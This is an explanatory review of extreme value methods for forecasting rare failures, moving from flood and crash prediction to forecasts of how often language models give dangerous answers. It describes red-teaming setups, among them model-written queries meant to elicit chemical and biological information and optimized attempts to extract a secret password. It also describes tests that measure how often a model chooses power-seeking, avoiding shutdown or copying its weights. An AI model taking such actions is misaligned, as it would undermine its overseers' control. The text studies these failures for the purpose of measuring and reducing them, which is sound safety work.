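Sisson, Pericchi and Coles (2005), in *A case for a reassessment of the risks of extreme hydrological hazards*, compared what different models would have predicted from the earlier records. They did the same for Lake Managua in Nicaragua, where Hurricane Mitch brought more than double the previous maximum amount of water in 1998. The table gives the return period, the average time between events at least as large, under each model.

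| Model of the annual maximum | Venezuela, 1999 | Lake Managua, 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel (ξ fixed at 0) | 17.6 million years | 823,570 years |
| Generalized extreme value (ξ estimated) | 4,280 years | 916 years |
| The same, averaged over plausible parameter values | 660 years | 311 years |

The last row comes from a Bayesian calculation. Its return periods are shorter because the heavier tails among the plausible values make a disaster much more likely.

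For Lake Managua, the fitted shape was 0.21, with a standard error of 0.11. The earlier records were about nine times as probable under the best model with a free shape as under the best Gumbel model. That is a modest difference in fit, but freeing the shape shortened the return period about 900-fold.

When analysts used daily rainfall instead of annual maxima and modelled two seasons separately, their estimated return period for the Venezuelan rainfall fell to about 131 years. With that return period, such an event would have about a one-in-three chance of occurring within 50 years. But they did this work after the disaster, knowing which event their models had to make plausible.

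A free tail shape can also produce forecasts that are hard to believe. For San Juan in Puerto Rico, the Bayesian model with a free shape predicted a one-day rainfall of 1,404 mm once in 1,000 years, while the Bayesian Gumbel model predicted 343 mm. Hydrologists strongly objected to Sisson and colleagues that such forecasts may be physically unrealistic, and engineers may not be able to afford to build for them. An analyst who knows the upper limit for certain can cut the distribution off there, but Sisson and colleagues recommend keeping the full model when the limit is uncertain.

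### Crash rates from near misses

Traffic engineers use the same theory to estimate how often vehicles will crash at a junction without waiting years for enough crashes. Songchitruksa and Tarko introduced the approach in 2006 for right-angle crashes at urban junctions, using the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) notes that the approach needs neither accident records nor a fixed ratio of near misses to accidents. It does assume that traffic behaves smoothly enough for the pattern among near misses to continue up to a collision.

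In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) tested the idea on five junctions with traffic lights in Leeds, England. They simulated an hour of traffic five times at each junction, using a driving model trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic. For each near miss they recorded the shortest time to collision, which is the time left before two vehicles would collide if neither changed speed or direction. They reversed its sign so that higher values were worse and zero meant a crash. Then they chose a threshold, fitted a generalized Pareto distribution and calculated the probability of reaching zero.

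They compared the forecasts with police records for 2021 to 2023, which the simulation had not used. When they fitted each simulated hour separately and averaged the results, all five forecasts fell within the 95% intervals around the recorded crash rates. For example, they forecast 4.25 crashes a year at the junction with the most crashes, where the police had recorded 2.67, and 0.24 at another, where the police had recorded 0.67. Forecasts from a standard rule-based traffic simulator were unusable because they were either zero or came from invalid fits.

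Directly counting crashes in the learned simulation gave far worse estimates than extrapolating from its near misses. At the junction with 2.67 recorded crashes a year, the count implied 47,304 a year. The researchers suggest that the driving model's training data contained many near misses but few or no crashes, and that the model therefore had not learned how crashes happen.

Five correct forecasts out of five is weaker evidence than it seems. Two of the junctions each had three crashes in three years, which is compatible with any rate from 0.21 to 2.92 crashes a year. A forecast of 1.5 crashes a year at every junction would also have been correct all five times. The researchers also scaled up simulations of the morning rush hour to represent every hour of the year.

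The forecasts were sensitive to how the researchers grouped the data. When they pooled the five hours before fitting, only three of the five forecasts fell within the intervals, and one dropped from 1.79 crashes a year to 0.01. All the pooled fits had negative tail shapes and therefore ceilings. At the junction where the forecast dropped to 0.01, the ceiling was within about a tenth of a second of a collision, so a small change in the fit could have reduced the forecast to zero. At another junction the ceiling fell short of a collision, so the forecast was zero, although the police had recorded two crashes there in three years.

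## Can a small evaluation forecast the worst query in deployment?

The traffic researchers in Leeds estimated crash rates from near misses, and Jones and colleagues apply a similar idea to queries. A query with an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 is the equivalent of a near miss, even if the model has answered it safely every time. Their Gumbel-tail method extrapolates from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in an evaluation set.

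### How the forecast works

The tester first measures the elicitation probability p of each of the m evaluation queries. Most of these probabilities lie very close to 0 and none can exceed 1, so the tester converts each one to an elicitation score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

where ψ is the Greek letter psi. The score rises with p but has no upper or lower limit. It is −2.9 for p = 10⁻⁸, −1.5 for p = 0.01, 0.4 for p = 0.5 and 4.6 for p = 0.99.

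The method assumes that the scores have an exponential upper tail, the case ξ = 0. For high scores, the logarithm of the survival function is then a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. To fit the line, the tester takes the ten highest scores and estimates S at the i-th highest as i/(m + 1). *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* infers this convention from a published graph. The tester then finds a and b by least-squares regression of ln S on the scores.

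To forecast the worst of n queries, the tester finds the score that one query in n exceeds. Setting S equal to 1/n and solving for the score gives

Q_ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

Undoing the transformation turns this score into a probability, Q(n) = exp{−exp[−Q_ψ(n)]}. The original paper mistakenly prints the first formula with −b. In terms of p, the line is a power law, so −ln p for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold.

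The line also gives the other two measures of risk. For behaviour frequency, the tester finds the n at which Q(n) equals the chosen threshold, and the frequency is 1/n. For aggregate risk, the tester simulates the deployment by drawing a random percentile for each query, taking p from the evaluation results if the percentile lies within their range and from the line if it lies beyond it.

### A worked forecast

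Suppose the fitted line puts the 1-in-100 query at p = 10⁻⁶ and the 1-in-1,000 query at p = 10⁻⁴. In base-10 logarithms, −log p falls by one third, from 6 to 4. It falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in n, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The 1-in-100,000 query therefore has p ≈ 10^−1.78, or about 0.017. The worst query in an evaluation of 1,000 would fail about once in 10,000 answers, but a deployment of 100,000 queries would be expected to include one that fails about once in 60.

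The forecast is sensitive to the slope. The table keeps the 1-in-100 query at 10⁻⁶ and changes only the second value.

| p of the 1-in-1,000 query | Forecast for 1 in 100,000 | Forecast for 1 in a billion | p exceeds 0.5 for one query in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−4.5 | 0.003 | 0.16 | 2.5 trillion |
| 10^−4 | 0.017 | 0.45 | 2.4 billion |
| 10^−3.5 | 0.064 | 0.73 | 36 million |

For a deployment of a billion queries, the three forecasts of worst-query risk differ by a factor of less than five, because none can exceed 1. The forecasts of behaviour frequency differ by a factor of about 70,000. Chance alone could easily produce such differences. If the middle row were correct, the highest of 1,000 scores would vary between random evaluation sets by nearly twice the change between neighbouring rows. Fitting ten scores instead of one makes the fitted line somewhat more stable, but the method gives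 a single forecast with no uncertainty interval. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as one of the improvements still needed.

### Why the tail might be straight

The theorem on maxima allows three types of tail, so Jones and colleagues needed a further reason to expect the Gumbel type. They found one in research on how language models improve with training. A model's loss is the average of −ln p over the text it predicts, and it falls roughly as a power of the computation or data used in training. Choosing the worst of n queries is also a kind of optimization, in which n takes the place of the amount of training. If the same rule applies, −ln p for the worst query falls as a power of n, which is the straight line above.

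They offer this analogy only as intuition. Training adjusts a model in response to its errors, so each step builds on earlier ones, whereas each random query is drawn without using the results of earlier queries. The two processes could follow similar curves, but the results on training don't imply that they do.

The theorem on maxima doesn't guarantee a straight line either. If the scores followed a normal distribution, their maxima would also have a Gumbel limit, but ln S would bend downwards and a straight line would eventually give forecasts that were too high. The straight line also implies that worst-query risk approaches 1 as the deployment grows, so it can't describe a model for which no possible query has an elicitation probability above, say, 0.01. The case for the method therefore depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

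### Tests on dangerous information

The largest tests covered 19 pieces of dangerous information, ten about chemicals and nine about biological agents. The researchers had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained to be helpful without the usual refusals, write 100,000 queries meant to elicit each piece. They discarded queries that already contained the key term of the answer. The target models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants.

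The researchers divided the queries for each target into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 and separate deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They made a forecast from each evaluation set and compared it with the highest elicitation probability in the matching deployment set.

Sampling enough answers to measure the true rate of harm for so many queries would have taken too much compute, so most of the tests used one of two proxies calculated from the model's token probabilities. One was the probability that the model would answer with a particular sentence, word for word. The other was the probability that the model would produce the key term in that sentence, given that its answer had begun with the words before it.

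Neither the sentence proxy nor the keyword proxy is the probability of a harmful answer. The sentence proxy counts only one wording of the facts, so it may be far too low. The keyword proxy gives higher values, but it represents an attacker who can write the beginning of the model's answer.

As a baseline, Jones and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to all the elicitation scores in the evaluation set and calculated the expected maximum of n draws from it. They call this the log-normal method because it assumes −ln p is log-normally distributed. The table gives each method's average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was ten times too high or too low.

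| Forecast | Proxy | Gumbel-tail error | Log-normal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | Sentence | 1.67 | 2.37 |
| Behaviour frequency | Keyword | 0.80 | 3.66 |
| Aggregate risk, m = 1,000 | Sentence | 1.29 | 2.52 |

Gumbel-tail forecasts of worst-query risk were typically off by a factor of about 50, compared with about 240 for the baseline. Yet 72% of the Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by an average of at least 3.4 powers of ten, or a factor of about 2,500. Jones and colleagues also report a higher success rate, 86%, for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. A developer who makes only one forecast cannot tell whether it is one of the bad ones.

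The Gumbel-tail method's error, averaged over all deployment sizes, fell from a factor of about 105 with 100 evaluation queries to about 22 with 1,000, while the baseline barely improved. With 100 evaluation queries and a deployment of 10,000, the method was no better than the baseline. The results for the largest deployments are based on few independent trials, because 100,000 queries are enough for only one deployment set of 50,000 or more.

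The Gumbel-tail forecast of worst-query risk was too low in 34% of cases and the baseline in 72%. Even a perfect estimate of Q(n) would fall below the worst of n queries about 63% of the time, whereas Jones and colleagues say an unbiased method would be too low half the time. The Gumbel-tail method therefore overestimates Q(n) more often than a comparison with 50% suggests. Overestimating is the safer mistake, since a forecast that is too low gives a developer false confidence.

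For behaviour frequency, the researchers used thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 and drew 1,000 random evaluation sets for each target. They made forecasts only where fewer than one query in m exceeded the threshold, so a typical evaluation set would contain no such query. The Gumbel-tail forecasts were off by a factor of about 6 on average, and the baseline forecasts by a factor of about 4,500. The baseline's error was so large because moderately underestimating the highest probabilities leads to a much greater underestimate of how often they occur, as the last column of the worked example shows.

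Averaging the Gumbel-tail forecasts from all the random evaluation sets reduced the error to a factor of 2.4. A developer with one evaluation set can't do this, so the factor of 6 is more relevant.

For aggregate risk, the researchers simulated deployments of up to 500,000 queries by drawing repeatedly from the 100,000 queries. The Gumbel-tail forecasts from 1,000 evaluation queries were off by a factor of about 19, and the baseline forecasts by a factor of about 330.

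### Sampling whole answers

A smaller experiment came closer to measuring real harm. Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted an answer as a failure if it contained the key term. They used only targets for which all 100 trial queries had elicitation probabilities below 0.5. For each target, they took 10,000 queries and sampled 100 answers per query. If fewer than ten queries produced the term, they sampled 500 answers per query instead, because a query with no observed failures has an estimated p of zero and so no usable score.

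Forecasts of the worst query among 1,000 to 10,000, made from evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that the worst query in deployment would match the worst in the evaluation set gave an error of 0.47, a factor of about 3. (The paper's main text gives the forecasts' average absolute error as 0.172, but its appendix gives 0.12.) In 75% of the cases where the highest elicitation probability was below 0.5 in evaluation but above 0.5 in deployment, the forecast was also above 0.5. This figure doesn't count false alarms.

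These errors are much smaller than the factor of 50 for fixed sentences, but the two aren't comparable because most of these extrapolations were shorter and the probabilities were much larger. If the true worst-query risk is 0.6, for example, a forecast can be too high by a factor of at most 1.7. The keyword is also a crude test for harm, since a refusal that mentions it counts as a failure and a harmful answer that avoids it counts as safe.

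Sampling at this scale takes a lot of compute. Jones and colleagues point out that only the ten highest elicitation probabilities enter the fit, so a tester could stop sampling early from queries whose probabilities are unlikely to be in the top ten. They also suggest importance sampling as a way to measure each probability with less compute.

### Misaligned choices

The method can also apply when no one is trying to misuse the model. Companies that build products on a language model usually give it a system prompt, a set of standing instructions about its role. Some system prompts might make the model more likely to take misaligned actions, even if the company did not intend this.

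To test this, Jones and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in 21 fields, such as sales and medicine. They combined these with 107 questions, each giving the model a choice between two actions. One action involved gaining power, avoiding shutdown, or moving the model's weights or other important information elsewhere. They treated each system prompt as a query and used the probability that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose this action as p.

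The average absolute error in worst-query risk was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. Jones and colleagues describe this as an error 2.5 times lower. However, the average includes questions for which some system prompt in the evaluation set already made the misaligned action more likely than not, so the developer would have seen the problem without a forecast. On the remaining questions, the error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the baseline.

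When the researchers combined the answers to ten questions into one score, the two methods had similar errors. The Gumbel-tail method was again much better at forecasting how many system prompts would push p above 0.5. Its forecasts were typically off by a factor of 11, compared with about 12,500 for the other method.

The researchers acknowledge that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may differ from what it does in an open-ended task. But because the system prompts described ordinary assistants, the results suggest the method isn't limited to queries written to cause harm.

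### Choosing how to spend a testing budget

Red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, could use the forecasts to decide which model should write their test queries. In one experiment, the choice was between queries from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and, for the same money, 10 to 100 times as many from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Across 223 combinations of prices and budgets, the forecasts identified the better choice 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that won more often. When the two options' worst-query risks differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

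The forecasts tended to be too high, and longer extrapolations had larger errors. This would favour Haiku, which had more queries and so needed a longer extrapolation.

In the example that Jones and colleagues plot, the highest elicitation probability rises faster with Sonnet's queries than with Haiku's, so the slope of the line depends on which model writes the queries as well as on the target model. Pernice and Aranguri suggest in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* that the pattern may reflect how much the prompts in a dataset differ in the harm they provoke, more than how much a model's answers vary in any one situation. A line fitted to one source of queries may therefore not hold for another.

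### The distance to real deployments

In the tests of worst-query risk, the deployment set was between 10 and 900 times as large as the evaluation set. A deployment of a billion queries would be a million times as large as an evaluation set of 1,000. Jones and colleagues used smaller deployments because they needed to measure the true answer, and they argue that larger ones require only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale. In the worked example, however, reaching 100,000 queries takes two tenfold steps beyond the evaluation set, and reaching a billion takes six. An error in the slope affects every step, and the tests provide little evidence about whether the tail remains straight that far out.

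A developer could shorten the extrapolation by continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release. Jones and colleagues propose tracking the highest probability as a warning signal and refitting the line as queries arrive, to forecast how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk. The forecast would then also depend less on how closely the original test queries resembled real ones.

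### Predicting the effect of new wordings

Angell and colleagues tested whether their importance-sampling estimates, which cover any harmful answer rather than one fixed sentence, could predict the worst case in a second set of queries. They used Grok-3 to write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, then randomly assigned 30% of the resulting 7,725 queries to an evaluation set and 70% to a deployment set.

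Let F(t) be the share of evaluation queries whose estimated elicitation probability is at most t. If n new queries come independently from the same distribution, the chance that all of them stay at or below t is about F(t)^n, so the chance that at least one exceeds t is about 1 − F(t)^n. Angell and colleagues found that this formula gave reliable predictions for the deployment set at different thresholds.

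The paper presents the calculation as an application of extreme value theory, but according to its appendix, the calculation doesn't rely on the theory's limiting distributions. It doesn't fit a tail to the data, so it assigns zero probability to any query worse than the worst one in the evaluation set. With about 2,318 evaluation queries and 5,407 in deployment, the predicted chance that some deployment query exceeds a level just below the highest evaluation result is 90%, but the predicted chance of exceeding the highest result itself is zero. Yet in a random split of this size, the worst of all 7,725 queries lands in the deployment set 70% of the time.

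The deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set, so the experiment gives little evidence about forecasts for deployments several orders of magnitude larger than the evaluation. Paraphrases of the same request also appeared in both sets. The evaluation set contained an average of between seven and eight paraphrases of each request, and there was about a 96% chance that it included all 309 requests at least once.

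The experiment does support the claim that results for some wordings of a request can predict the worst case among other wordings. This is useful because small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. For one request, a paraphrase raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 0.0015. But users will also make requests that the tester never thought of. A stricter test would put all 25 paraphrases of a request in either the evaluation set or the deployment set, so that the deployment set contained only new requests.

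Angell and colleagues suggest using their estimates in the Gumbel-tail method, which would allow a tester to extrapolate beyond the worst query observed.

### Tests on newer models

Most later work on rare failures has taken other approaches. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods for estimating rare events in language models and names only Jones and colleagues as an example of forecasting by extrapolation.

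*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* tests the Gumbel-tail method on eleven newer open models, six from the Qwen3 family and five from Gemma 3. The queries were 85,601 prompts that real users had sent to a chatbot and that the WildChat dataset marks as toxic. The elicitation probability was the chance that the model's answer would begin with an offensive word, which is easy to calculate but is a weak indicator of how harmful the whole answer is. The paper doesn't repeat the experiment on dangerous information, because replicating it would have required releasing potentially dangerous material.

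Each forecast used 44 prompts, less than half the size of the smallest evaluation set in the original tests. For every model, the median forecast over 200 random draws was too low for at least some deployment sizes. Where each model's forecast was worst, the true worst-query risk was 5 to 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

Errors of this size aren't surprising with so few prompts, since the original forecasts from 100 queries were off by a factor of about 105 on average. The direction of the errors is more worrying, because the original forecasts usually overestimated worst-query risk.

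## When does the tail forecast give the wrong answer?

The Gumbel-tail method extends a straight line from the ten highest scores in an evaluation set. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum) identifies two assumptions behind this. The logarithm of the survival function must stay nearly linear in the score out to deployment scale, and the evaluation set must include the kinds of query that will score highest in deployment.

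They also split the forecast's error into parts. For a large evaluation set,

forecast − highest deployment score ≈ rank term + curvature term − hidden-mode term.

A positive total means the forecast is too high. The rank term comes from random variation in the ten fitted scores, and the curvature term comes from a bend in the tail. The hidden-mode term, also called the occupancy term, comes from a rare kind of query that the evaluation set lacks.

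### A tail that bends

Normally distributed scores fail the first assumption, although their maxima have a Gumbel limit. The theorem on maxima lets the scale aₙ change as n grows, but a straight line keeps the scale fixed at its value for the evaluation set. For normal scores with a standard deviation of 1, the score rises by 0.76 from the 1-in-100 query to the 1-in-1,000 query, but by only 0.39 from 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion. A line through the 1-in-100 and 1-in-1,000 levels rises by 0.76 at every tenfold step and reaches 7.7 at 1 in a billion. The true level is 6.0, and only about one query in 120 trillion would exceed 7.7.

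The table extends a line through the 1-in-100 and 1-in-1,000 levels of four distributions.

| Distribution of scores | Line's forecast for 1 in a million | True level |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential with mean 1 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| Normal | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 1.03 | 0.999999 |
| Pareto (exceeds x with probability 1/x³) | 26 | 100 |

Whether the forecast is too high or too low depends on how the hazard rate changes with the score. The hazard rate at a score t is the share of queries scoring at least t that lie within a small step above t, divided by the size of the step. An exponential distribution has a constant hazard rate, so the log of its tail probability falls in a straight line. If the hazard rate rises with the score, as it does for normal and uniform scores, high scores become rare faster than the line implies and the forecast is too high. If the hazard rate falls,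 as it does for Pareto scores, the forecast is too low.

A larger evaluation set sometimes helps. Schwarzer and Niekum show that when the evaluation set and the deployment grow in proportion, the curvature term for normal scores becomes small compared with the rank term. For Pareto and bounded tails, the curvature term stays comparable to the rank term at every size.

### The bias of a straight tail

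Even if the tail is perfectly straight, the forecast tends to be too high. With 1,000 evaluation queries, the method treats the highest score as the level that one query in 1,001 exceeds. That matches the average probability, but the method fits its line to the logarithm of the probability. Averaged on that scale, the highest score's probability of being exceeded is about one in 1,780. The tenth-highest score is much closer to its assumed position, at one in 105 instead of one in 100, so the fitted line climbs too quickly.

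Fitting ln S as a function of the score adds to this, because it gives a faster rise than fitting the score as a function of ln S, unless the ten points lie exactly on a line.

The bias grows with the length of the extrapolation. For an exponential tail and a deployment ten times as large as the evaluation set, the average forecast of Q(n) is really the level that one query in 3.9n exceeds. For a deployment 1,000 times as large, the figure is one in 17n, and for a deployment a million times as large, the same formula gives about one in 150n. This may partly explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts of worst-query risk were too low in only 34% of cases.

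Schwarzer and Niekum derive adjusted positions for the ten scores that remove the average bias on an exponential tail. The random error is harder to reduce. They measure errors in units of the rise in score when queries become e (about 2.7) times rarer. With 44 evaluation queries and 891 in deployment, the average bias is 1.0 unit, but the root-mean-square error is 3.2. Of all the forecasts they consider that shift and scale with the ten scores, the best would still have an error of about 2.3. Some of this error is unavoidable because the highest deployment score is random.

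The forecast usually errs on the high side, but this isn't a dependable safety margin because the size of the error depends on the length of the extrapolation and the shape of the tail. A bend in the tail or a kind of query missing from the data can easily outweigh it.

### Scores from real conversations

Schwarzer and Niekum analysed conversations from WildChat to see how real tails behave. WildChat was also the source of the toxic prompts in their test of eleven models. They used four families of scores: the length of the assistant's reply, the improbability of its text under the model Qwen3-0.6B, the probability of harmful words, and a rating from Detoxify, a toxicity classifier. They used the ten highest scores among 5,000 conversations to forecast the highest score among 50,000.

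With an exponential tail, the average forecast would be 0.79 units too high at these sizes. For reply length, it was about 1.85 units too high. For improbability, the forecast was 1.13 units too high using the mean of −ln p over a reply's tokens, but 0.66 units too low using the sum. Forecasts of harmful words and toxicity ratings were also too high on average.

For reply length, harmful words and toxicity, the hazard rate rose towards the top of the range, much as it does for a uniform distribution. This suggests bounded tails (ξ < 0), for which a straight line eventually gives impossible forecasts. Increasing the evaluation set from 1,000 to 25,000 conversations, while keeping the deployment ten times as large, didn't solve the problem. Only the error for average improbability moved towards the value expected for an exponential tail.

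The cause of each error is less certain than its size, because the estimated curvature of the tail depends on the window of scores used. For reply length, a narrow window gave a curvature term of −4.71 units and a wide one gave +2.48. The unexplained remainder changed in the opposite direction, so the total error stayed at about 1.85 units.

For the toxic prompts, by contrast, forecasts of a similar score, the probability that the answer begins with an offensive word, were too low for all eleven models. A developer therefore can't assume a tail type that suits one score will suit a similar score on other queries, or correct every forecast by the same amount.

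Fitting more than ten scores doesn't reliably help either. With the 500 highest scores, the forecasts for reply length went from too high on average to 1.51 units too low, while the average error for average improbability grew to 6.65 units too high. The developer could estimate ξ for each score instead of fixing it at zero, but the intervals would be much wider, and the forecast would still describe only the kinds of query in the sample.

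### A kind of failure missing from the test

Let r be the share of queries that belong to a hidden failure mode. If the m evaluation queries and the n deployment queries are independent draws from the same distribution, the evaluation set contains no query from the mode with probability (1 − r)^m. The deployment contains at least one with probability 1 − (1 − r)^n. The chance that the mode is absent from the test and present in deployment is therefore

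(1 − r)^m × [1 − (1 − r)^n].

Suppose a mode has a frequency of 10⁻⁴, the test has 1,000 queries and the deployment has one million. The first factor is then 0.905 and the second is practically 1, so the test misses the mode about 90% of the time, although the deployment contains about 100 queries from it. The table repeats the calculation for other frequencies.

| Frequency of the mode | Expected queries from it in deployment | Chance that it is absent from the test and present in deployment |
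|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 99% |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 10% |

At these sizes, any failure mode with a frequency between about one in 1,400 and one in 1.4 million is more likely than not to be missing from the test and present in deployment. This range spans a factor of about 1,000, the ratio of the deployment size n to the test size m, so a larger deployment widens it and exposes the developer to more kinds of hidden failure.

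A rare mode can make the forecast far too low. In the middle row of the earlier worked forecast, where the 1-in-1,000 query had p = 10⁻⁴, the line implied that p exceeds 0.5 for one query in 2.4 billion. Suppose the line is correct for ordinary queries, but one query in 10,000 belongs to a mode with p = 0.9. The true fraction of queries with p above 0.5 is then about 240,000 times the forecast.

Fitting a generalized Pareto distribution instead of a straight line doesn't solve this problem. If the mode is absent from the test, the 1,000 scores are an ordinary sample of the other queries, just as they would be for a model without the mode, so any formula that uses only those scores gives both models the same forecast. A heavier-tailed fit might happen to be right for the model with the mode, but it would then be far too high for the model without it.

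Recalibration corrects a new forecast using earlier cases in which both the forecast and the true result are known. This can help if a similar hidden mode appears in every case. If earlier forecasts were all too low by about the same amount, the developer can raise the next one. But the developer can't use this correction to detect a new kind of failure, or to tell which of two models with identical test scores has it.

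A larger test can help, but only if it is much larger. By the rule of three, a developer needs about 30,000 random queries for a 95% chance of including at least one from a mode with a frequency of 10⁻⁴. If the test includes only one, the other nine of the ten highest scores might come from ordinary queries, and the line would describe neither group well. For a 95% chance of including at least ten from the mode, the developer needs about 157,000 queries. Importance sampling can reduce these numbers, but only if its proposal distribution can produce queries from the mode.

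### An earlier dispute about image classifiers

In 2018, a similar problem led to a dispute about CLEVER, a score that uses extreme value theory to estimate how well an image classifier resists adversarial examples. These are images altered slightly to make the classifier give the wrong label. A successful attack shows that a change of a certain size can fool the classifier, but a better attack might need a smaller change. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, wanted to estimate a size below which no attack could succeed.

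The method starts with the classifier's margin, which is its output for the correct label minus its output for another label. The classifier changes its answer when the margin reaches zero. If the margin is g and can't fall faster than a rate L anywhere near the image, then no change to the image smaller than g/L can produce the other label. For example, with a margin of 2 and a maximum rate of 10, a change must be at least 0.2 to produce the other label.

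The maximum rate is the largest gradient of the margin in a region around the image, and it is very hard to calculate exactly for a large network. CLEVER estimates it by measuring the size of the gradient at many batches of random points in the region. It fits a reverse Weibull distribution to the largest value from each batch and uses the upper limit of the fitted distribution as L. A distribution with an upper limit is reasonable here because the theory requires the gradient to have a finite maximum. But if L is too low, CLEVER overestimates the safe distance.

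Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that CLEVER estimates a bound without guaranteeing it. He described a classifier that rounds its input to one of a fixed set of levels, so its output changes in steps. The gradient is zero between steps, and the random points CLEVER samples almost never land exactly on a step. CLEVER would therefore rate the classifier as extremely robust, although an attacker could fool it with a small change that crosses a step.

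CLEVER's theory excludes functions with sudden jumps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a very steep ramp. The theory covers the resulting function, but random points can still miss the ramps. If the ramps occupied a millionth of the range of a single input, 1,000 random points would miss all of them 99.9% of the time. Every sampled gradient would then be zero, even though the true maximum is enormous. Goodfellow also pointed out that rounding errors can hide gradients in the same way, and that CLEVER gives no warning when this happens.

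Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that they had designed the score for developers who know how their network processes an image. These developers can ignore a rounding step when calculating the gradient, since the rounded image is almost the same as the original. They tested this on a 121-layer network with 100 images. For randomly chosen wrong labels, the average score was 0.356 without any masking step, 0.262 when the network first rounded the colours and 0.278 when it first compressed the image, so masking did not make the network look more robust. All three scores were below 0.528, the average size of the changes that a strong attack needed to fool the network.

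The reply works for masking that the developer knows about. Goodfellow had already accepted that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates in that case, and the reply doesn't answer his objection about unnoticed failures. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) makes the same point as Goodfellow, that CLEVER provides only a statistical approximation to the bound. Researchers still treat CLEVER as a standard way to estimate L, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) includes it in its review of such methods.

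### Training a model to suit the forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. They start with many large sets of queries for which they can measure every score. They randomly split each set into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set, fit the line to the evaluation set, and measure its squared error on the highest scores in the deployment set. They then adjust the model's parameters to reduce this error, with a penalty for changing the model's ordinary behaviour. They use a new random split at each training step because the model would otherwise overfit to one split.

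Their main language-model experiment is a password game. Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, receives a system prompt containing a secret password and an instruction never to reveal it. Each query is an attempt to extract the password, and p is the probability that the first token of the reply is the password. Three of the 935 queries for each password are much more effective than most because an automated search optimized them against the model. A random evaluation set of 44 queries has about an 87% chance of including none of these three.

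In the second experiment, an agent crosses a grid of 64 squares to reach a goal. About 0.15% of the layouts contain many traps, and the rest contain none. The score is the agent's expected regret, which is how far its reward is expected to fall short of the best possible. With 96 layouts for evaluation and 1,920 for deployment, the formula above gives about an 82% chance that the evaluation set has no layouts with traps and the deployment set has at least one.

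The researchers compared their method with recalibration and with training that directly reduced risk (in the grid, by increasing the agent's reward). The table shows the factor by which each method reduced the squared forecast error on passwords or layouts held out of training.

| Method | Password game | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibration alone | below 6 | 6 |
| Direct risk reduction | below 6 | 15 |
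| Direct risk reduction with recalibration | below 6 | 26 |
| Forecastability training | about 60 | 14 |
| Forecastability training with recalibration | about 75 | 52 |

In the grid, forecastability training produced more accurate forecasts than ordinary reward training only after recalibration. It did produce a somewhat better agent, cutting the worst regret by a factor of 3.5, compared with 2.6 for reward training.

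In the password game, both kinds of training reduced the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude. At that level no deployment would ever reveal the password, so a more accurate forecast has little practical value. Forecastability training had a clearer advantage in doing less damage to ordinary answers. Models trained this way answered at least 14 of 16 ordinary prompts normally in every run, while models trained directly to reduce risk answered between zero and nine.

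Both experiments use artificial mixtures designed to make the original forecast fail. The method also worked on larger models, up to 8 billion parameters, though the first attempt at that size reduced the squared error by a factor of only 1.44. After the researchers strengthened the system prompt and generated new adversarial queries, the factor was at least 131 at all four model sizes. On toxic WildChat prompts, the first training runs ruined the models' replies, but a gentler version of the method kept the replies normal and reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2.

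### Whether a straighter tail is safer

A model that failed on every query with probability 0.9 would be perfectly predictable. Training for forecast accuracy alone could push a model that way, because raising the scores in the evaluation set corrects a forecast that is too low. In a password-game run with no protection against this and a fixed division of the queries, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, while the highest leak probability rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

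To prevent this, Schwarzer and Niekum mask the gradients, the signals used to update the model, so that a query's gradient is applied only if following it would lower that query's risk score. If a forecast is too low, training can lower the highest deployment scores towards the line but can't directly raise the evaluation scores to meet them. The protection is incomplete because all queries share the same model parameters, so an update that lowers one score can raise another. They therefore also measured the risk after training.

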